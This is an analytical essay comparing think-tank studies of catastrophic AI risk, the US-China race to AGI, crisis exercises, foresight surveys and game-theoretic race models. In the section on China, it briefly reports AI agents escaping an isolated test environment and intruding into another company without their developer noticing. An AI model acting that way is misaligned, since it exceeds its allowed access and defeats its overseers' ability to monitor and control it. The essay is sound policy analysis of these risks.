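| Integration into complex systems | People and connected systems handle the AI badly | Operators who trust it too much; failures that spread quickly |
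| Conditions of development | Pressure on developers makes their systems less safe | Commercial and geopolitical competition; too little safety research |

Drexel and Withers expect catastrophes to come mostly from combinations of faults. Suppose several banks adopt a new trading model because their competitors have it. The model is overconfident in unusual markets, the staff have stopped checking its trades, and each bank's sales push down prices for the others. No single fault would cause a crash on its own, and a regulator who tested only the model might miss most of the danger.

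A CNAS paper from June 2024 concluded that AI did not yet significantly change catastrophic risk in any one field, at least not in an obvious way. That judgment was soon outdated. By November 2025, CNAS was citing a test of practical virology on which GPT-4 Turbo had outperformed 43 percent of experts in 2023 and OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent in 2025. CNAS had good reason to shift from describing the hazards to preparing for them, although answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as making a pathogen.

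### Is China the likeliest source?

The most contentious claim in the 2024 report is that AI catastrophes have an "outsized likelihood" of starting in China. Drexel and Withers base this on the Chinese Communist Party's efforts to accelerate AI development, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of information about accidents. Drexel and a colleague, Kelley, had published an article on China and AI risk in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites that article when it criticizes the use of a supposed arms race with China to justify abandoning established safety thresholds. The criticism does not fit the 2024 report well, since Drexel and Withers wanted more testing of AI models.

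The expected number of catastrophes from a country is the number of serious accidents there multiplied by the share that become catastrophes. Haste mainly increases the number of accidents, while mismanagement and censorship mainly increase the share that become catastrophes.

The evidence on haste is weak. OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which CNAS described as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment. The United States also has far more opportunities for such accidents. By CNAS's own figures, it had 74.4 percent of the world's computing power. If accidents rose in proportion to computing power and China had all the rest, China would need 2.9 times as many accidents per unit of computing power to match the American total.

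China is also not always in a hurry. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that its policy cycles between control and growth, depending on how Chinese leaders see their technology and economy. According to Lawfare, any company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must first register and submit a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages, and 748 services had completed registration by the end of 2025. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the view that China is simply rushing, although it would not necessarily prevent an accident like OpenAI's, which happened during internal tests and not in a public product.

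The July incident gives more support to the argument about censorship. Because Hugging Face and OpenAI both disclosed it within days, other companies could check their own test environments. A Chinese company might have had to wait for permission to warn anyone. But openness did not help OpenAI quickly notice what its own agents were doing, so the American response was also flawed.

Censorship also makes the comparison hard to test. Suppose the United States has 10 accidents and 80 percent become public, while China has 20 and only 20 percent do. The public record would show eight American accidents and four Chinese ones. A list of American incidents therefore cannot refute Drexel and Withers's claim, and none of these incidents was a catastrophe by their definition. But the same lack of information should have made them less confident.

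Nuclear accidents, which CNAS authors often use as a comparison, give mixed support to the argument about authoritarian government. Chernobyl fits it, but Fukushima happened in a democracy with a free press. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (Just Security, 2025) identifies Fukushima as the only other nuclear disaster to reach the top of the international severity scale. That article, by Janet Egan of CNAS and Cole Salvador, applied the Chernobyl warning to the United States within a year of Drexel and Withers's report.

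### What to have ready before a crisis

Egan developed that warning with Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). They call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". The government is responsible for national security and has secret knowledge about weapons and enemies, but the companies know how the models work. The companies' safety promises are voluntary, and keeping them becomes more expensive as models improve. Google, for example, had promised to report on its systems' capabilities but released Gemini 2.5 Pro more than a month before publishing a full safety evaluation.

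Egan and colleagues want the government to build three capacities in advance. The first is situational awareness, which means knowing what new models can do. To build it, they would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, in charge of AI risks across agencies, give it enough money and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. The second is policy agility, for which they propose a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council, with contingency plans for particular AI emergencies. The third is incident response, which would involve regular exercises with companies, updated instructions for cyber emergencies and a formal review after each incident.

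Egan and colleagues prefer this to early regulation because the first rules would have to be based on projections, which have often been wrong. In 2022, forecasters put the chance of an AI system officially winning a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 percent, but a Google system won one. Such surprises are also a reason not to wait for complete evidence, because protective measures take time to develop. They therefore propose preparing measures early and applying them when the evidence arrives. For example, officials would draft a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary arrangements fail.

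Preparing measures in advance could limit how far AI advances before they take effect. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can carry out kept doubling every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, then by a rough calculation AI could handle tasks more than 30 times as long by the time a law that took two years to pass was in place. If officials had already drafted a measure and could impose it in three months, the tasks would be only about one and a half times as long.

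To impose the draft that quickly, officials would need the legal authority and would have to agree that the voluntary arrangements had failed, which companies might well dispute. A law passed in advance is slower to adapt, but the government does not have to win that argument during a crisis.

Egan and colleagues argue against heavy regulation mainly by pointing to Europe, whose organizations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2 percent in 2024. The European Union's AI Act took effect only in August 2024, so it cannot explain most of that fall, though older rules, such as those on data protection, may have contributed. Egan and colleagues concede that regulation alone does not determine competitiveness and mention higher American salaries as another cause.

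Their other two cases are about public trust. They note that the accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet after it and Chernobyl the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. A badly handled AI accident could likewise produce a reaction out of proportion to the harm. In aviation, by contrast, early industry leaders asked for federal safety rules because passengers were afraid to fly. Egan and colleagues say the industry grew partly because oversight was unified under the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958.

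The aviation industry wanted binding rules while it was still young, which counts against preferring agile regulation. Egan and colleagues respond that aircraft fail in clear, observable ways, whereas the risks of AI are more varied and speculative. That is a fair reason to keep AI rules adjustable, but it gives less support for leaving tests of dangerous capabilities voluntary.

### AGI by assumption

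In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes stipulates that AGI is imminent or already exists, rather than trying to forecast it, and asks what follows for the United States and China. This lets him avoid an argument that nobody can settle. Nine months earlier, an article in The Dispatch (2025), also carried on CNAS's website, had urged humility because "no one knows whether AGI is possible".

All of Stokes's conclusions are conditional on AGI arriving. A measure that costs $1 billion and would save $20 billion if AGI arrived is worth its cost only if the chance of AGI is above 5 percent. Stokes doesn't estimate that chance, so officials have to make their own estimate. His advice to balance near-term and long-term AI bets is sensible partly because the near-term investments would still be useful if AGI never came.

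He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale loss of control
- wider political effects

Loss of control differs from the others because it could weaken both the country that built the system and its rival. Stokes therefore sees a shared interest in keeping AGI under control, according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026). Drexel and Withers had treated China mainly as a source of danger. Stokes also examines China's intentions through four lenses and finds that AGI is not the guiding goal for the country's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, which further weakens the argument from haste.

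Stokes mainly argues that AGI does not bring dominance by itself, because a country must also be able to convert the technology into power at a reasonable cost. If running an AGI to plan supply routes costs more than the fuel it saves, the army gains nothing from that use. Institutions also have to change how they work, and Stokes accepts that conversion may sometimes be unworkable.

History offers some support. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of technology and great powers, writes that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He allows that AI could be different, especially if AI systems speed up their own improvement and adoption. RAND has studied this possibility as "decisive economic advantage", in which an early lead in AGI reinforces itself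 until it becomes lasting dominance.

Any military advantage for the country that gets AGI first begins when it puts AGI to effective military use and lasts until its rival does the same. Suppose that the United States gets AGI in year 0 and needs five years to put it to effective military use, while China gets it in year 2. If China also needs five years, the United States has an advantage from year 5 to year 7. If China needs only three, the United States has no advantage. Self-improving AI would change this calculation if the leader's head start also shortened the time it needed to put AGI to military use.

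### Military power in four phases

Stokes divides the coming competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. The same concern about military capability leads to different choices depending on the phase.

While both countries are pursuing AGI, neither has weapons based on it. Their governments mostly have to decide how much to spend on AI they can already use, such as software for drones and logistics, and how much to spend on AGI, which may not arrive. Stokes also sees this as the time to learn how to track the other side, and he wants Washington to monitor the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. This is harder than monitoring a nuclear program because chips, data centers and skilled engineers all have civilian uses, so their presence doesn't prove that a secret program exists.

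A country has its strongest reason to act when its rival is close to AGI, but it may still have poor evidence of how close the rival is. Suppose one in ten suspicious programs is near AGI, and intelligence agencies flag 80 percent of those but also 20 percent of the rest. Out of 100 programs, they would flag 8 that were close and 18 that were not, so fewer than a third of the warnings would be right. Better monitoring would matter more at this point than a wider choice of weapons.

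Stokes nevertheless sets out increasingly dangerous options for a United States that finds itself behind, from diplomacy and faster American development to espionage, cyberattacks and finally bombing. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes his observation that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and his judgment that bombing carries the most risk of escalation. After the South China Morning Post emphasized military strikes in its headline, Stokes explained on X that analyzing an attack was not the same as recommending one. Readers could easily miss the distinction, because he does recommend an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China.

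Once one country has AGI, bombing becomes less useful and more dangerous. The owner may have copied or moved the system, so an attacker would not know which buildings to hit or whether destroying them would be enough. The lagging country would do better to shorten the other's lead, and it has until the owner converts AGI into usable weapons to catch up. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and he warns that American intelligence agencies have not been organized to collect technical secrets on this scale for decades.

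When both superpowers have AGI, the advantage depends on which armed forces use it better. The country that developed AGI second could still be ahead if its commanders adopted the technology sooner or its factories could build more of what the AGI designed. The two countries' systems might misread each other in a crisis, so lines of communication would become more valuable. Neither country could remove the other's capability by destroying a few data centers.

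Stokes focuses on China developing artificial general intelligence first. But American companies led in 2026, so his options, like the responses in Cyber Surprise, may interest Chinese planners at least as much as American ones. That gives Washington a reason to make its intentions clearer.

### What an argument can find that an exercise can't

Five mechanisms and four phases give 20 combinations, or 30 if either country can lead in the middle two phases. One author can work through all of them with the same definitions and revise an earlier step when a later one fails. RAND would need 30 scenarios to cover them with exercises, and the exercises it ran in the year to October 2025 used nine.

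Stokes can also address slow processes. Conversion might take years and involve budgets, training and factories, but players in a two-hour meeting can do little more than accept the briefing's account of it. An exercise built around a sudden Chinese breakthrough may therefore make AGI seem more immediately powerful than it would be. Readers of a written argument can check each premise, such as whether AGI would be cheaper than the alternatives, and reject only those they doubt.

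But an author working alone is unlikely to discover how a group of officials would misunderstand one another. Stokes can list bombing as an option and describe its dangers without finding out whether a Principals Committee would agree on what the intelligence meant. RAND's players in Two Moonshots disagreed over a much simpler briefing. Exercises are also better at exposing gaps in practical knowledge, which an essay can easily skip over. The Robot Insurgency players, for example, realized that the government might not know which machines it needed to disconnect.

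The exercise that Stokes proposes could combine the two methods. Researchers could have players choose among his options and give several groups the same crisis with different intelligence. Some groups would have strong evidence of a Chinese breakthrough, and others would see only unusual orders for chips. Another team would play China, a role that RAND's Day After format does not include. If groups with weak evidence chose sabotage or bombing about as often as groups with strong evidence, Washington would learn that better monitoring alone might not restrain it.

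## AI in the foresight work of CSIS and the Atlantic Council

AI is usually one influence among many in the foresight work of CSIS and the Atlantic Council, and neither is known for a set of AGI scenarios like RAND's. The Atlantic Council asked hundreds of strategists about Taiwan, NATO, the dollar and the climate, as well as whether they expected AGI. Stokes, by contrast, assumed in his CNAS report that AGI would arrive. CSIS has tested how experienced security professionals and language models respond to international crises.

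### What the Atlantic Council's strategists expect

The Atlantic Council's Scowcroft Center publishes *Global Foresight* every year. For the newest edition, *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), it surveyed 447 people from its network of strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025. The respondents are citizens of 72 countries, but 231 are American and only one is Chinese. About three-quarters are men, and a similar share are over 50. The results reflect the expectations of one well-connected professional community and provide almost no evidence of how strategists in Beijing see AI.

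In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) report that 58 percent of the strategists they surveyed expect AGI by 2036. The survey defined AGI as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task", a definition close to that of Pavel and colleagues. Pavel and colleagues cite AI researchers who gave AGI an even chance by 2047, so the strategists seem to expect it sooner.

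The 58 percent figure is the share of respondents who expected AGI, not the probability that it will arrive. If those respondents put the chance at 60 percent and the rest put it at 5 percent, the average estimate would be about 37 percent. Officials therefore can't use the figure to decide whether a measure that helps only if AGI arrives is worth its cost.

Respondents are also fairly optimistic about AI. In the latest survey, 56 percent expected it to have a positive effect on global affairs over the next decade, and 32 percent expected a negative one. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) reports the survey from a year earlier, which 357 people answered.

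| Share of respondents who | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Change larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect | 58% | 56% | No |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect | 29% | 32% | No |
| See job losses and disruption from technology as the biggest threat to prosperity | 6% | 14% | Yes |
| See war between major powers as the biggest threat to prosperity | 28% | 30% | No |
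| Expect China to try to take Taiwan by force | 65% | 70% | No |

Aylward and colleagues present the small rise in negative views as a sign of growing concern about AI. With groups of this size, chance could plausibly explain any change in the positive share of less than about 7 points. Fear of job losses grew by more than chance would explain, although different people may have answered each year. The shift on Taiwan is also convincing over two years, because the figure was 50 percent in the edition before these two.

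At least 28 percent of the latest respondents expect both AGI and a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force, since the shares expecting each, 58 and 70 percent, add up to 128. The overlap could be as high as 58 percent. Aylward and colleagues do not compare answers across questions when they discuss the AGI result, though they do elsewhere, for example showing that people who expect democracy to decline are also more likely to expect the United Nations to lose influence. It would have been useful to know whether people who expect AGI are more worried about Taiwan, because RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" depends on that connection.

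Two of the Council's own economists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, think the 58 percent of respondents who expect China to be the leading economic power by 2036 are probably wrong. They calculate that if both countries kept growing at their 2025 rates, China's economy would overtake America's in 2041. They mention American dominance in AI investment as a strength, but their calculation leaves out any effect of AGI on growth, even though most respondents expect AGI by 2036.

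The Atlantic Council's technology staff are divided too. In interviews published with the survey, Graham Brookie called general AI "highly likely" within ten years. Tess deBlanc-Knowles doubted that more data and computing power would necessarily produce it. Emerson Brooking thought progress would soon hit something like a ceiling, but Epoch AI's index of the most capable models had shown no slowdown by September 2026.

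DeBlanc-Knowles also described how a loss of public trust could slow AI development without a treaty or a war, a path that the AGI scenario sets mostly neglect. About 60 percent of American adults already do not trust AI to be fair and unbiased. If a series of accidents followed, consumers might lose confidence, businesses would see AI as riskier to adopt and investors would pull back. Such a slowdown is a plausible version of the halt that none of RAND's eight futures fully depicts, though it would probably affect commercial products more than secret government programs.

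### Three worlds in 2035

The 2025 edition also included fiction. In *Three worlds in 2035*, Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo describe three possible futures, which they say are not forecasts. None of them includes AGI. In the next edition, the interviews about AI replaced the fiction as the third part.

AI matters most in the scenario "The reluctant international order", in which international institutions survive without recovering their old authority. In 2029 a doomsday cult uses AI and synthetic biology to develop a deadlier, more contagious strain of smallpox. Intelligence services and Interpol stop the cult at the last minute. The scare leads the United States, China, Russia and most other governments to set up an agency for AI and biotechnology, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Technology companies and scientific organizations join governments as full members.

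The scenario is weakest in assuming that fear would lead to cooperation. COVID-19 killed millions of people and worsened relations between Washington and Beijing, so a plot that killed nobody might not lead them to cooperate. In RAND's "The Corked Bottle", governments also sign an agreement after a scare, but the two leading powers cheat. Engelke and colleagues do not say how their agency would catch a member that cheated. Biological research is easy to hide, and a company with a seat in the agency would help write the rules for its own models.

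"China ascendant" describes China becoming the most influential country and does not mention AI contributing to its rise. American leaders are preoccupied with a weak economy and bitter politics at home. China revives its growth, courts other governments and wears Taiwan down with sabotage, cyber operations and propaganda. No single Chinese action is dramatic enough for the United States to risk a war over. In 2030 Taiwan's government accepts a settlement that ends its defense cooperation with other countries.

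RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" reaches a result similar to that of "China ascendant", but through China's better use of AGI. Comparing the two suggests that a lead in AI would not be enough to protect American influence if Washington neglected its allies. The danger in "China ascendant" would be hard to rehearse in a crisis exercise because the scenario contains no emergency.

The third story, "Climate of fear", treats AI mainly as a user of electricity. Data centers add to energy demand, which grows faster than renewable supply, and some technology companies move into nuclear power. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise often recommended looser energy regulation to help American developers. In "Climate of fear", where about 150 million people have left their homes because of the climate, that advice would have a drawback that players were not asked to consider.

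### A randomized test of a rival's AI

CSIS's Futures Lab has run games as experiments. In early 2023, it held a series of simulated crises between nuclear powers for *Algorithmic Stability*, which CSIS published in 2024. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about how far the rival had built AI and machine learning into its military and other security agencies. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other ways, so a difference in their choices would probably be due to what they knew about the rival's AI.

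The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. Regardless of what they knew about the rival's AI, players generally tried to combine several instruments, such as diplomacy, economic pressure and military force. The study's other main finding was that AI would change what countries attack by giving them more reason to strike the networks connecting a rival's sensors, commanders and weapons. Such strikes are risky against a nuclear power, which might interpret the loss of its networks as the start of a larger attack.

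This design includes a comparison group, which RAND's Day After exercises lack. The result suggests that RAND's Cyber Surprise players may have acted boldly partly because of the crisis itself, and not only because of China's AI system. But those players were already losing access to Chinese networks, which gave them a direct reason to hurry.

A study can also find no observable effect because it was too small to detect one. In a hypothetical case where knowing about a rival's advanced AI raised the share of players choosing military force from 50 to 65 percent, an experiment with 30 players in each group would miss the change about four times in five.

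The games also took place only a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and they concerned the use of AI within existing security agencies. Players who had never seen an AI system break into a network had little reason to treat a rival's AI as decisive. The study is good evidence against assuming that any military use of AI will upset deterrence, but it provides little evidence about AGI. CSIS could learn more by repeating the games with players who have read about Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion.

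### What a language model would advise

The Futures Lab has also tested what AI would recommend to a government. Its Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, released in 2025, uses 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, alliances and cooperation between states. Researchers gave the scenarios to seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Chinese model Qwen2 72B.

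Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. All seven models also varied their advice by country to some degree, often recommending less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom.

The difference between countries is probably the more important result. If American planners used one of these models to simulate both sides of a crisis, it might portray China as more restrained than the United States for reasons unrelated to Chinese policy, and the planners could mistake the model's bias for a prediction about Beijing. The ranking of the models is less useful now because newer versions have replaced all of them. A ministry choosing an AI adviser would have to repeat the test on the model it meant to use, and again after each update.

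A benchmark made of separate questions can also understate the danger in a long crisis. Suppose one model recommends escalation 10 percent of the time and another 20 percent. Over five independent decisions, the chance of at least one such recommendation is about 41 percent for the first and 67 percent for the second. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because each move changes the next situation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game closer to a real crisis in this respect, with AI players acting for two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. As the title suggests, League and Dawson think the causes of escalation by AI are still unknown.

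Officials may want forecasts from AI as well as advice. The Atlantic Council's technology staff put questions from the 2036 survey to chatbots, but those interviewed were skeptical of AI forecasting. DeBlanc-Knowles would not trust current systems to forecast world affairs reliably, because world affairs depend so much on human decisions that follow no stable pattern. Trisha Ray could imagine people and models making better predictions together. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* describes a more modest use that CSIS is working on. Its researchers want AI to help mediators organize documents and track proposals across drafts, while people keep responsibility for judgment and relationships.

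CSIS also addressed the larger contest over AI in *AI and Grand Strategy: The Case for Restraint*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, published in January 2026. Two months earlier, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) complained of "a great deal of hype" about military AI's effect on deterrence. She cited the claim by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's work on superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. Her doubts are consistent with the result of the 2023 games, but those games did not test superintelligence, so they cannot settle the argument.

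The Council's survey and the two CSIS studies address different questions, and planners could learn from applying all three methods to the same crisis. For example, they might find that most strategists expect Washington to hold back over Taiwan, but that experienced players choose force in a game and the model advising them recommends it. Planners who had only the survey would be reassured. They would see the problem in the game, and testing the model would help them judge whether replacing it might reduce that problem.

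### AI as a background trend

For the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt and Segal conducted a similar survey centered on AI, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. They asked foreign policy experts how advanced AI, and the rules and institutions that might govern it, would affect the global order by 2035, then placed the answers on a grid of four possible worlds. Their approach is better suited to studying how AI might alter the balance of power, while the Atlantic Council's broader approach is more useful to an official deciding how much attention AI deserves compared with alliances or the climate.

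The broad approach also covers harms that don't depend on AGI. In a short essay in *Global Foresight 2036*, Dominique Ramsawak writes that AI systems may leave out some cultures or reduce them to stereotypes because the systems' training data come mostly from North America and Western Europe. She thinks small island states could use their votes and voices at the United Nations to press for standards. Such countries hardly appear in scenarios about a race between the United States and China.

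The main thing missing from the three stories is detail about the companies that build AI. Nobody in them has to decide whether to release a dangerous model, secure it against theft or hand it to the government. AI companies appear as members of an international agency or as electricity customers. The stories therefore give officials no practice in the decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI forced on them in 2026.

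In another of the edition's essays, Nikita Shah examines the part technology companies play in wars. Several defended Ukraine's networks in 2022 without any government directing them. Elon Musk reportedly cut Starlink's internet service there that September, disrupting a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which was one reason Taiwan built its own satellite system. Shah warns that Apple and other American companies with large interests in China might act less decisively in a war over Taiwan. She does not extend the argument to AI developers, but Taiwan would face a similar risk if its defenders relied on an American company's model to find and repair flaws in their networks. The company could withdraw the model, or hesitate to keep supplying it, just when an attack began.

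## The race and the first-mover advantage

People who say that the United States and China are in a race to AGI may be making up to four claims: that both states are trying to reach it, that being first matters, that the lead lasts, and that hurrying makes development less safe. Someone can accept some of these and reject others. If China isn't trying to build AGI, the United States might still gain a great deal from having it, but would have little reason to hurry. If both are trying and the loser can copy the winner within months, the winner gains little by being first.

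Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* separates the issues in a similar way, into three questions: whether AI will keep accelerating toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or plateau, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is truly racing or plans to imitate later. Two answers to each question give eight futures. None of the questions is about whether speed makes AI more dangerous, so a strategist could work through all eight futures without considering the main argument for slowing down.

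The scenario sets treat the four claims differently.

| | Both are trying | Being first matters | The lead lasts | Speed costs safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Assumed in most futures | Varies | Varies | Part of "The AGI Coup" |
| Predd and colleagues | Written into the briefing | Players disagreed | Players wanted a way to judge | Players disagreed on how much |
| CNAS | Questioned | Not automatically | Depends on how a state uses AGI | Accepted as a possibility |
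| Abraham and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Included in the payoffs | Assumed |

Among the eight futures, "The New '90s" depends on a lasting American lead, while in "Cold War 2" neither country can keep one. The Two Moonshots briefing gives China a program and a deadline, and leaves players to debate what winning would bring. *Superpowers and AGI* questions the premise most, though CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing and warns that a race could increase the risk of war or disaster.

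### The prisoner's dilemma with numbers

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the best-known model of such a contest, the prisoner's dilemma, at RAND in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if each betrayed the other.

Abraham and colleagues replace the suspects with their two countries. Each country chooses a pace and receives A for winning the race or B for losing it. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which stands for dangers such as new weapons, uncontrolled AGI or a war between great powers.

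A is 10 and B is 4, the invented values from earlier. Let x be 0.3 and c be 1. Each cell shows the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| c = 1 | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: baseline** | 7, 7 | 4.8, 7.2 |
| **United States: accelerated** | 7.2, 4.8 | 6, 6 |

If China keeps to the baseline, the United States gets 7.2 by accelerating and 7 otherwise. If China accelerates, the United States gets 6 by accelerating and 4.8 otherwise. The United States therefore does better by accelerating, whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both accelerate and get 6, when each would have got 7 if neither had. In general, this happens when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. That product is 1.2 here, as in the earlier example.

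Now suppose both governments come to see the danger as twice as great.

| c = 2 | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: baseline** | 7, 7 | 3.8, 6.2 |
| **United States: accelerated** | 6.2, 3.8 | 5, 5 |

A country that accelerates alone now sees its payoff drop from 7 to 6.2, so mutual caution has become a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing its choice alone. Mutual acceleration is also still an equilibrium, because a country that slows down alone drops from 5 to 3.8. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a newsletter item about the study, describes a shared view that the risks outweigh the benefits as "opening the door to cooperation". That is accurate, but each government would still have to believe that the other would cooperate.

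In this model, the bad equilibrium remains however large the danger is, even if c were 1,000. Once China accelerates, the United States suffers c whatever it does, so by slowing down it would lose opportunities worth 1.2 and make nobody safer.

The result depends on the debatable assumption that both countries suffer the harm even when the cautious one gets to AGI first. If they suffered it only when an accelerating country won, slowing down would reduce the danger, because it would leave some chance that the safer system arrived first. With the same numbers, caution would become the best reply to either choice once c rose above 4. Abraham and colleagues suggest a related change for future work, in which two hurried programs are more dangerous than one. Their basic model assumes that one country's caution does not make the world safer if the other is already accelerating, and whether that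 is true matters greatly for American policy.

Different views of the risk could also prevent cooperation. If the United States put c at 2 and China put it at 1, China would accelerate no matter what the United States did. The United States would then accelerate too, although it would have preferred an agreement.

### Choosing again each round

Countries can revise their plans as AI improves, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case both countries collect a return on the AI they have so far. Each gets C if both are cautious, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. If the countries must fix their pace at the start, mutual caution is stable when

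((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The left side is the net gain that accelerating brings when AGI arrives, which counts for less if AGI is a long way off. The right side is the advantage of caution over accelerating until then.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. But this holds only if countries earn more by being cautious while they wait, and companies that release products faster may well earn more. Suppose p is 0.9, so AGI takes ten rounds to arrive on average, and a country earns 1.1 per round by accelerating alone but 1 when both are cautious. The perceived danger would have to exceed 2.1 for mutual caution to be stable, compared with 1.2 in the single game. In this case, a long wait makes cooperation harder because the small commercial gains add up.

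Cooperation becomes much easier if countries can respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The country that accelerated first would gain an advantage for one round and then face a dangerous race. With the same numbers, and a return of 1 per round when both accelerate, the perceived danger has to exceed only 0.21 for cooperation to hold.

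This works only if each country can see what the other is doing before the next round. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, because a government has to detect cheating before it can punish it. The model has no set round length, and whether a round lasts a month or a year would matter a great deal to inspectors.

### Root's games of sabotage

Root starts with a single prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. He then adds three complications: repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI breakthroughs. Each strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable.

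The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repetition lets the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model punish cheating. One possible explanation is that losses carry over. A country set back by sabotage this year starts next year in a weaker position, so both sides have more reason to strike early. Repetition can therefore help or hurt cooperation, depending on whether a victim can still punish the attacker.

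Root's last extension offers a way out of the race by including risks that build up over time, such as misuse, AI systems with unintended goals and the spread of AGI to others. Because these risks threaten both countries, they could give both a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. An agreement would be stable only if each country expected to lose more than it gained by breaking it.

The risk from sharing AGI accumulates over time and can come to outweigh the gain. Suppose that letting AGI spread to other countries creates a 3 percent chance of catastrophe each year, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and that a government could gain 10 by giving AGI to an ally. Over one year the expected loss is 3, so the government shares the technology. Over ten years the chance of catastrophe rises to about 26 percent and the expected loss to about 26, so the government does better by keeping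 the agreement. A government that looks only a year or two ahead might still break it.

Nonproliferation also requires less of the two leaders than a slowdown would, because both could keep whatever AGI they had. They would still have to protect it from theft and stop their own companies from releasing it.

Sabotage may be less attractive than in Root's opening game. In another RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If a laboratory could recover from an attack within days, its rival would gain little from attacking and would still risk retaliation.

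### What the models cannot settle

The models show what follows from a set of payoffs, but people disagree about the payoffs. Neither model can establish how much the winner would gain over the loser, how much danger rushing adds, or how Chinese leaders judge either amount. Other writers have studied similar contests with different assumptions and reached very different conclusions.

In *The Suicide Region*, David Tan models countries that race despite the risk of a global catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which appears to be another version of the paper, explains that they race because leading is better than following, even when both have a negative expected value. For example, a country that expected to lose 5 by leading and 10 by following would join the race. The paper argues that voluntary pauses would probably fail because they leave those payoffs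 unchanged.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more hopeful. They argue that cooperation may reduce the risk of military escalation. They raise the value of cooperation in their matrix from 3 to 5 and conclude that it is robustly promising. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, goes further and argues that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence.

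The choice of game also depends on which decision the writer has in mind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and getting them first lets it take 2 from its rival. Building is then each country's best choice, although both would be better off if neither built. Deciding whether to use the weapons against a rival that can strike back is a different game. AGI involves at least as many separate decisions, including whether to develop it, steal it, sabotage it or use it in a war.

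The models can still help officials decide which facts to investigate. If the loser's payoff in the first matrix rose from 4 to 8, the gain from accelerating would fall from 1.2 to 0.4, and a perceived danger of 1 would be enough to make mutual caution stable. Evidence that second place is tolerable could therefore encourage cooperation as much as evidence that AGI is dangerous.

### Whether speed could make the race safer

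Most critics of the race want it to slow down, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could be safer. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors wrote separate papers, and the editors did not ask them to agree on what "AGI" or "race" meant.

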